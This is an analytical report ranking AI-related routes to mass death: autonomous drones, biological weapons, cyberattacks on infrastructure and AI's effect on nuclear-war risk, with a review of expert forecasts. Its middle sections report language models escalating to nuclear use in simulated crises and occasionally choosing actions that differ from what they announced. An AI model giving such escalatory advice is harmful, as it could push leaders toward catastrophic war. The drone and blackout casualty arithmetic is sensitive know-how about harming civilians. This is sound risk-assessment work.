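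The success rate against civilians might be much higher or lower. Ukraine uses many of its drones for scouting or attacking vehicles, so the share of attack drones that kill someone must be higher than the calculation suggests. Soldiers at the front also have jammers, shelters and training that most civilians lack. But people in a city can go indoors, and a light drone can't do much to a concrete building. After the first hour or two of an attack, the drones would probably find few people in the open.

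Production is a weaker barrier than it was when Maas and colleagues wrote. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and concluded that states would struggle to get enough autonomous weapons for a global catastrophe. One country at war now deploys millions of drones a year, though these are small and the forecast presumably counted larger aircraft. Maas and colleagues did acknowledge that catastrophic attacks "could come into range" if commercial supply chains all switched to making autonomous weapons, and that a confrontation between major powers might persuade governments to expand production.

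Their other barriers have held up better:

- **Size.** A drone small enough to make by the billion can carry little fuel, computing power or explosive. Giving each drone a bigger warhead would let it kill more people, but then the supply of warheads would limit the attack.
- **Delivery.** The drones in Zaporizhzhia flew 14 km from the front. An attacker would have to bring millions of such drones close to several cities, or build larger and more expensive ones. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has put the same kind of Nvidia computer in a version of its long-range Shahed drone and in a cruise missile, so range may become less of a constraint for states.
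- **Secrecy.** Terrorists could hardly assemble a force of this size unnoticed. Ukraine did manage to damage more than 40 aircraft deep inside Russia in a covert drone operation, but a few dozen targets require far less equipment than a million.
- **Defences.** Alexey Turchin, who has studied the worst cases, thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if defences lag behind, prices fall extremely low (perhaps below $1 a drone), militaries adopt swarms as strategic weapons, and more advanced AI arrives late.

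Governments also have little reason to choose this way of killing a million people. Those with nuclear weapons can already threaten deaths on that scale, and those without them would invite retaliation long before reaching it. Maas and colleagues expect militaries to treat swarms as an addition to their existing deterrents. Among autonomous aircraft, the US Air Force is spending most on jets that cost about $30 million each. It wants just over 150 of them by the end of the decade, to fly alongside crewed fighters.

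Together, these barriers make a sudden swarm attack that kills a million people very unlikely in the next five years. A long war could kill that many more gradually. If drones kept killing 66,000 to 76,000 people a year in Ukraine, they would kill a million in 13 to 15 years, and a larger war between industrial powers could do so sooner. Most of those deaths would not be attributable to AI unless software had largely replaced human pilots by then.

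Most of the barriers don't apply when a government attacks people who can't leave and have no army. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression as uses of autonomous weapons that researchers have barely studied. A force besieging a city like El Fasher would not have to hide its drones, fly them far or fear retaliation. If one in five drones killed one person, killing 60,000 people would take 300,000 drones, which would cost $300 million at $1,000 each. Guns would be cheaper for anyone who had enough willing men, as the RSF did. Autonomous weapons would matter most to a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to kill, and we can't learn how many such rulers there have been by counting past massacres.

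### Whether the pace of battle will push people out

If commanders routinely let software choose targets, the number of drones a force could use at once would no longer depend on how many pilots it had. Scharre thinks competition may push armies in that direction even if their officers dislike it. An army whose weapons react in milliseconds has an advantage over one that requires human approval, so each side has a reason to drop that requirement once it suspects the other will. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if rivals' machines make worse decisions but make them faster.

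Scharre compares the possible result to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares too quickly for people to intervene. Markets have had "flash crashes" when these programs reacted to one another, and he fears a "flash war" that escalates in a similar way. No one has the authority to suspend a war as a stock exchange can suspend trading.

Machine control of weapons has existed on a small scale since the 1980s, in automatic air and missile defences. Armed forces have rarely let these systems fire automatically in combat, and there have been accidents, such as those in 2003 when US Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft. Scharre expects machine control to spread from these narrow uses until swarms of thousands of drones on each side fight along an entire front, with people giving only general direction. He expects this to happen "several decades from now".

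The strike on Zaporizhzhia came less than nine months after Scharre spoke, but it doesn't contradict his time scale. Russia needed only software that recognised one class of object and a cheap computer to run it. Coordinating thousands of drones that adapt to an enemy and to each other is a much harder problem. He himself stresses that 10,000 drones hunting separately are very different from 10,000 working together.

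Drones that don't coordinate may be enough to cause mass casualties, though. Coordination helps a swarm overwhelm an army's defences, but unarmed civilians have few defences. Attacks on civilians could therefore become possible much earlier than fully automated battle, which one estimate puts several decades away. Speed also gives armies a reason to automate combat with other armies, but no particular reason to kill civilians. Scharre thinks governments might accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than tanks or ships, because weapons that target people are less useful militarily and more people find them repugnant.

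### Biological weapons

AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition of AI-enabled warfare used here, because it would not find or attack a target. It still belongs in the comparison because people who fear that AI will kill millions often have this route in mind. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker exposes, so the number of deaths doesn't depend on the number of weapons, as it does with drones.

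The question is how much AI helps people who couldn't otherwise do the work, and answering it requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The models it tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

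Developers have been more cautious than this result alone would require. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released their most capable models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These safeguards are a precaution, not a measurement of how much the models help. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models for biological and cyber capabilities. Such tests can show that a model answers difficult questions correctly or completes a simulated task.

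To kill millions, an attacker has to want to cause a catastrophe, obtain what they need, succeed in practice, avoid the police, and overcome whatever public health measures follow. If AI doubles the chance of success at one of these stages and leaves the others unchanged, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. AI's help adds nothing if the attacker would have managed that stage without it or would fail at the next one anyway.

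Small probabilities can matter because the possible toll is so large. Suppose a biological attack that would kill 10 million people has a 0.5% chance of happening within ten years without AI, and a 1% chance with it (both probabilities are invented). AI would then add 50,000 expected deaths, more than the 35,000 from ten years of drone guidance at 3,500 a year. But the drone deaths would almost certainly happen, while there would be a 99% chance that the biological attack would not.

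### Cyberattacks on essential services

A cyberattack kills mostly by interrupting services that keep people alive. Physical attacks show how this works. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) reports that 29 drone strikes hit power and fuel facilities in 11 of Sudan's states between 20 October and 4 November 2026. The UN attributed the strikes to the RSF. Blackouts there threaten dialysis and surgery, spoil vaccines, and interrupt water supplies, pushing people towards unsafe water and raising the risk of cholera. The NRC report describes the same chain of failures in other wars, spreading from electricity to water treatment, hospitals, banks and telephones.

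Scharre expects AI to change cyberwarfare sooner than fighting with physical weapons, because software can act at machine speed and needs no fuel or transport. He thinks AI can already move faster than human defenders, and he worries about programs that copy themselves and adapt to defences. Attackers need only one weakness, while defenders must fix them all, and reckless attackers may give unpredictable AI more freedom than careful defenders will. AI could also help defenders find and repair weaknesses first, and he does not claim to know whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

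The death toll has to be estimated separately. The number of extra deaths is roughly the number of people who lose a service multiplied by the rise in their death rate while it is missing. If an attack cut power and water to 50 million people for a month, and one in every 1,000 died who would otherwise have lived, there would be 50,000 extra deaths, more than doubling the normal death rate. A million deaths would require 20 in every 1,000 to die. For that to happen, engineers would have to fail for weeks to restore even partial service, and the government and other countries would have to be unable to bring in enough water and fuel.

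A cyberattack on a power grid is more dangerous during a war, because bombing can stop repairs and a siege can keep out aid. The resulting deaths are also harder to attribute to AI. Russian missiles and drones forced rolling blackouts in Ukraine in October 2026, so a cyberattack on the same grid might have added few deaths to those explosives were already causing.

### Ranking the three

The table ranks the three by how soon each could cause many deaths and by how many deaths it could cause. A 1 means the soonest or the most deaths.

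| Route | How soon | How many | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | 2 | Armies use AI guidance routinely, and a drone that chose its own target has killed three civilians |
| Cyberattacks on essential services | 2 | 3 | AI can act at machine speed, and physical attacks show how blackouts harm people |
| Biological weapons | 3 | 1 | Contagion could spread far beyond the initial victims, but the randomized trial found no clear benefit to novices |

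Autonomous weapons rank first for timing because they are the only route here with documented deaths. They could plausibly kill thousands of people a year before 2030 by replacing pilots in wars already under way. Their rank for size is less certain. A million deaths looks possible by 2050 in a very large war or a genocide, though it would take tens of millions of drones at the success rates seen in Ukraine.

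Cyberattacks rank second for timing because the tools need no new factories or laboratories, and third for size because people can usually repair the damage. A prolonged failure of several countries' power grids would be far worse than the example above. Anyone who thinks such a failure is likely would have good reason to rank cyberattacks above autonomous weapons.

The ranking of biological attacks has the weakest evidence behind it. They rank first for size because of how many people diseases can kill, but no one has shown that AI would make a catastrophic attack much more likely. They could move up for timing if a trial with newer models found that novices completed far more of the work. None of the three looks likely to add a million deaths in the next five years, and the smaller number that AI-guided drones add is the most certain.

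These ranks cover only the people whom each weapon would kill directly or by cutting off services. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, argues that the key danger is strategic, because faster decisions and more accidents could help start a great-power or nuclear war in which older weapons would do most of the killing.

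## Judging how far AI makes a nuclear or great-power war more likely

AI could make a nuclear or great-power war more likely in three ways. A government could let a machine launch nuclear weapons (delegation). A leader could consult an AI model before deciding whether to use force (advice). AI could also change what leaders fear or how long they have to decide, even if no AI takes part in the decision (pressure). Advice and pressure probably matter more than delegation, though delegation gets most of the publicity.

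### Letting a machine launch

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the US think tank New America, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to AI. He gives technical, political and military reasons.

There are two technical reasons. Such a system would have to withstand an enemy who fed it manipulated data, which has proved very hard, and there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. He concedes that the technology may improve, so he relies mainly on political reasons. He argues that leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and the head of the Communist Party holds that post. An elected leader who proposed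 handing the decision to AI would face a public that distrusts it.

Militaries also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it to find and hit moving targets quickly, as US forces used Maven to do in Iran. Nuclear weapons, however, are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

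Governments have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control.

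These promises cover the decision to launch, but not the warnings and options that reach the person who makes it. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

Singer's essay argues that authoritarian leaders would never let a machine decide to launch a strike. A reader who commented on the essay accepted this for a first strike but not for retaliation, citing Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system from the 1980s for automating a retaliatory strike. Perimeter counts against Singer's claim, but a leader who automates retaliation may not feel that he is giving up the decision, because he has decided in advance what should happen if an attack kills him.

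Singer also warns that new weapons are cutting the time leaders have to respond. This strengthens the reader's objection, because leaders who expect to die before they can retaliate have more reason to automate retaliation. War on the Rocks describes delegation as both dangerous, because weapons could launch by accident, and potentially stabilizing, because it could make an enemy less likely to consider a nuclear strike.

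A machine therefore seems very unlikely to start a nuclear war without any human decision to attack. Automated retaliation after a false alarm is a more serious possibility, but a government would first have to build a system that could do this and leave it switched on.

### Asking a model for advice

The same reader expected leaders to consult AI even if they kept the final decision, because a president would surely want the opinion of an adviser that knew more than any human and could answer at any moment, if only as one among many. Singer had already argued that no leader would blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. They could both be right, because advice can influence a decision without replacing it. Singer also points out that leaders in a crisis tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. If a model drafted the options, those ideas would come from the model.

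The New Republic reports that the US Air Force has already awarded a company called Rhombus a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Stanley McChrystal, a retired US general who advises the company, claims that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security agencies did. Futurism reports that experts worry Pentagon officials could stumble into a nuclear conflict because a flawed AI system predicted it was unavoidable.

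In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models as wartime decision-makers by putting them in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that they could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have long since replaced the models in both tests, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But Lamparth's comparison with human experts is still unusual, and neither of the two main tests from 2026 includes one.

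### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the better known of these two tests, which Kenneth Payne ran at King's College London. In each game, AI models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each pair of models met in six games and each model played one game against itself, which gave 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

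In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the prompts left out the values and described the options only in words.

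The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won outright when its lead reached five points. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moved the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

| Threshold | Value | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Share of games where either side reached it |
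|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 125 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% | at most 14% |

Press coverage reduced this to one number, which Singer repeats when he writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is the share of games, not decisions, in which at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on a battlefield. This happened in 20 of the 21 games. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

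All-out strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Two of the wars were accidents that occurred after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation. Gemini started the third deliberately, the only such choice among about 650 in the tournament. Press reports of nuclear use in 95% of games and Payne's description of strategic nuclear attack as rare are therefore both accurate.

The share of games that include nuclear use also rises with the number of decisions in each game. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being nuclear use, 95% of games would include it (1 − 0.91^31). The 95% figure may also overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because the threshold for tactical use covers every action with a value of 450 or more. That includes a strategic threat, which has a value of 850 even though no weapon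 is fired.

The New York Post's headline said the models were more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts". Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't support that comparison. He does contrast the models' behaviour with the record since 1945, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers.

Other results are more relevant to the advice a model might give. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Nuclear-level actions led the opponent to back down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games, compared with none of four without a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns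 and then chose a nuclear campaign it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, which an accident turned into strategic war.

The scoring may explain part of the aggression. A side gained territory by choosing a higher step than its opponent, so conceding usually meant losing ground, and civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A sensible player could conclude that escalating was the way to win. But the rules can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.2 was passive and Claude aggressive under the same rules. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between scenarios.

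### A larger test, and what such tests can show

Jensen and colleagues published their benchmark in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. For an escalation prompt, the model had to recommend either no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

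Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, since some countries openly threaten early use. Adding a sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another about a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

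The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, and 24% of prompts produced a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a model once could therefore receive a nuclear recommendation that it would not repeat if asked again. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended no escalation most often, at 58%, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%.

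GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in nine of the 14 times it played a side in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 50 of its answers on Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. One reason is that a game includes many decisions. The games also had scores, deadlines and an opponent that remembered earlier moves, while the benchmark consisted of single questions. The same model can therefore look reckless or restrained depending on the test, so neither result predicts how it would behave in a real crisis.

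These tests can show that models differ, that an answer can change when someone repeats the question, and that a deadline can make a cautious model dangerous. A government could use them to reject an unsuitable system. They can't show how much AI advice changes the chance of war, because that depends on people as well. Suppose leaders consult a model in a share a of crises and follow its advice in a share f of those, and that following it multiplies the chance of war by k. The multiplier for advice is then:

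m = 1 + a × f × (k − 1)

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.2 for f and 2 for k, m is 1.1. If k is instead 0.5, because the model is more cautious than the human advisers it displaces, m is 0.95. The tests provide some evidence about k but none about a or f. Estimating k also requires knowing what human advisers would have recommended.

### Pressure on leaders

Singer thinks the larger danger is that AI makes humans more likely to choose war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

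He argues that countries in arms races have usually been able to fall behind without losing everything. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. Today China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Policymakers seem to regard AI differently, as a winner-take-all race in which the winner may stay ahead for good. Each advance by a rival then looks to them like a catastrophe, as when Americans called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment".

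Nobody knows whether an AI lead would be decisive, but leaders could act on the fear that it would be. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly links the risks countries take with AI in nuclear systems to beliefs about technological progress as well as to the progress itself. Scharre gives some reason to doubt how intense the AI race is by pointing out that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget.

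Fear could be most dangerous when it concerns a country's nuclear forces. Countries hide their missiles on mobile launchers and submarines so that no enemy can destroy them all in a first strike. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a RAND study arguing that an AI system for tracking those missiles would be destabilizing even if it only seemed capable. North Korea, for example, might build more launchers if it believed that US analysts could predict where its existing ones were. In a crisis, a government that believed its missiles could be found might fire them early for fear of losing them.

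AI could lead governments to miscalculate in several ways. It can produce convincing fakes, and Singer says such material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Models also make mistakes, especially in war, where past data may have little in common with the present. Singer worries most about overconfident people. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief helped hurry them into war, and their armies then spent four years in trenches. A similar belief, that AI favours whoever strikes first, is now common. Governments can count a rival's ships and warheads, but they can't easily judge the quality of its AI. The first real contest between two military AI systems will probably take place during a war.

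Singer's argument about machine speed concerns weapons more than computers that make decisions. Hypersonic glide weapons fly about as fast as long-range ballistic missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, partly because of AI-enabled guidance. Singer says this could leave less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond, instead of 15 to 30. People make worse decisions under such pressure. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

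Only part of this risk is attributable to AI. If engineers could have built similar glide weapons with older guidance software, AI's share would be small, even if the weapons were very dangerous. Short warning also matters less to a government that is confident its submarines would survive an attack, because it can wait to confirm the warning before retaliating.

Using AI in conventional war could also make nuclear war more likely. Hirsh reports that experts find it increasingly difficult to separate decisions about nuclear targets from decisions about conventional ones. For example, software might list a radar station as a conventional target when the enemy also relies on it for nuclear warning. The enemy might then mistake a strike on the station for the start of a nuclear attack. It is therefore less reassuring that militaries use AI mainly outside nuclear operations.

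### RAND's six pathways

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak discuss many of the same issues in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

| Pathway | How it could lead to war |
|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state gains a large advantage from AI and sees a chance to attack |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before a rival gains such an advantage |
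| Lower costs of aggression | Leaders expect a war to cost fewer lives and less money |
| Unrest at home | AI causes economic upheaval, and leaders direct public anger at a foreign enemy |
| Accidents | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended |
| Distorted decisions | AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice |

They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and international institutions also reduce the risk.

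Judging by other work, preventive war and distorted decisions seem the most credible pathways. Singer's history of arms races shows how fear of falling behind can raise tensions, and preventive war requires only that leaders believe a rival will gain a decisive advantage. The tests of language models show that the models can give bad advice, but not that leaders would take it. The evidence on unmanned weapons is more ambiguous. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), existing research suggests that these weapons might influence leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

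The main weakness in the reassuring conclusion is that AI could erode some of the restraints it relies on. Deterrence weakens if a government thinks its missiles are vulnerable, and leaders need time to manage a crisis. But these restraints have survived many changes in technology, and a leader who feared AI would still have to fear nuclear retaliation.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also make war less likely, most obviously by improving early warning. In 1983, a Soviet computer system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). Software that compared data from several kinds of sensor might have caught the mistake before it reached him. People often use this case to argue for keeping humans in control, but it is also a reason to improve warning technology.

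A more accurate warning system may not lower the risk of a mistaken launch, because people may rely more on a system that is usually right. The expected number of mistaken launches is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each one. If AI halved the number of false alarms but tripled the chance that leaders acted on those that remained, the expected number would be 1.5 times as high (0.5 × 3). Showing officers the data behind a warning and including false alarms in their training could help prevent overreliance.

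Using AI to verify arms-control agreements raises a similar problem. Governments sign these agreements more readily if they can detect cheating, and AI could search satellite images for undeclared missiles far faster than human analysts. But an attacker could use the same system to locate missiles. AI would probably help verification most where missing a few launchers does not matter much, or where it counts weapons at storage sites without tracking them in the field.

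AI could also help with some less dramatic tasks. Software that finds faults in computer code could assist the "failsafe reviews" that nuclear experts rated highly in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Reliable translation could speed up messages between leaders during a crisis. Payne suggests using simulations to test ways of communicating in a crisis, provided researchers first learn where models do and don't reason like human leaders. A model might also be a useful adviser if it were assigned to argue against whichever option a president heard first.

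### The size of the multiplier

None of these sources measures m, the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of a nuclear or great-power war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about AI's destabilizing role rest on literature reviews, hypothetical scenarios and illustrative wargames. Payne's simulation and the benchmark add data about models, but not about governments.

The arguments do limit the plausible values of m somewhat. Singer's implies that m is above 1, though he doesn't indicate how far above, and that delegation contributes almost nothing to it. RAND's conclusion doesn't require m to be close to 1, because a nuclear catastrophe is unlikely even without AI. Suppose the chance of one over 20 years is 4% without AI and 5%, the experts' median forecast, with it. AI would then cause a catastrophe in one future in 100, which most people would call unlikely, but m would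 be 1.25 and AI would be responsible for a fifth of the risk.

Several small effects can also combine into a larger one. If arms racing made crises 20% more common, and bad advice and shorter warning times made each crisis 25% more likely to end in nuclear war, m would be 1.2 × 1.25, or 1.5. If better warning then cut that likelihood by a third, m would return to 1.

The table shows what different values would mean, assuming that a nuclear catastrophe would kill 100 million people on average and that the published forecasts already include AI's effect.

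| m | Share of the risk attributable to AI | Expected deaths added over 20 years, at a 5% risk | Expected deaths added over 20 years, at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −11% | −560,000 | −110,000 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 450,000 | 90,000 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.7 million | 330,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 million | 500,000 |

For the next five years, a value between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable, because the restraints that RAND's researchers describe are still in place and most of the mechanisms add to existing rivalries. This is a judgement, and someone who expected large gains from better warning could defend a value slightly below 1. After 2030, the value could be much higher if governments come to believe that AI is about to give one of them a permanent advantage.

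AI could raise the chance of a conventional great-power war by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear one. Cheaper weapons and fear of a rival's progress might make leaders readier to fight, while deterrence still discouraged them from using nuclear weapons.

Researchers could measure part of m by giving some teams of officials an AI adviser in a simulated crisis, leaving similar teams without one, and comparing how often each group escalated. As steps toward this, Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios and studying how people and models make decisions together. Such an experiment would not capture the effect of an arms race, because no country is isolated from the race, which leaves no comparison group.

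## Reading expert forecasts that set the two risks side by side

Forecasts that cover both war and AI are a useful check on estimates based on death counts, drone statistics and simulated crises. But forecasters have seldom compared human-directed war with AI-enabled warfare directly. They have mostly compared the risk from nuclear weapons with the risk from AI of every kind, or estimated the risk from AI alone.

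### The 2022 tournament

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked through four stages and refined their forecasts in teams. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute paid participants for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast. The table gives the median forecast of the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

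| Forecasters and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear risk divided by AI risk | 50 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| AI experts, AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. Their nuclear forecast implies a nearly constant risk of about 0.06% a year until 2030 and 0.07% a year from then to 2050. Their AI forecast implies a yearly risk about thirty times as high after 2030 as before it. So the ratio of 50 reflects a belief that AI had almost no chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. That belief is the most outdated part of the forecasts, which closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

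The 12 nuclear experts in the tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, a little under twice the superforecasters' estimate. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the AI experts' estimate was almost seven times the superforecasters'. The institute found that, overall, experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, so estimates of nuclear risk depend less on which group is asked than estimates of AI risk do.

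The ranking reverses for human extinction. The superforecasters thought AI was half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but five times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% versus 0.074%). The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and the nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons. Presumably many forecasters thought that people in remote places would survive a nuclear war but might not survive an AI system that was trying to kill everyone.

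There are reasons to distrust both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophes. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 probably cost about $60 million to train. The experts' median was $65 million.

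Months of discussion changed few minds. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks from every source, but that skill shows only that they understood their fellow participants. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give a high risk for nuclear weapons, so some of the difference between two groups may come from how readily their members give high probabilities for any disaster.

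The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. When a reader of the institute's announcement asked whether the same effect could explain the experts' high figures for AI, an institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could change which of two small risks ranks higher.

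The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. But by the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet working on any of the risks. They may have thought that nuclear war was the larger problem but that AI was getting too little attention for its size.

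### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI, in a three-year series described in *Introducing LEAP*. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe. Respondents gave separate forecasts for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and for one with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the AI experts' median forecasts.

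| AI progress up to 2030 | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The forecasts for rapid progress are close to those the AI experts gave in 2022, at least for 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the last column by dividing each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes, then taking the median. This avoids comparing cautious people with pessimistic ones.

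With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the risk from AI was 2%, or 30% of the total. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. These estimates are rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts seem to expect rapid progress to add AI risk without changing the other risks much.

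The 5% covers war, natural pandemics and everything else, and the published results don't divide it up. But the shares do limit where war could rank. If AI is 30% of the risk, war would have to make up at least 43% of the rest to match it (30 / 70). The 2022 superforecasters' estimates put war above that threshold. They gave nuclear weapons 4% and all causes together 9%, so nuclear weapons made up about 58% of the non-AI risk. If AI is 67% of the risk, war could not match it even if war accounted for all the rest.

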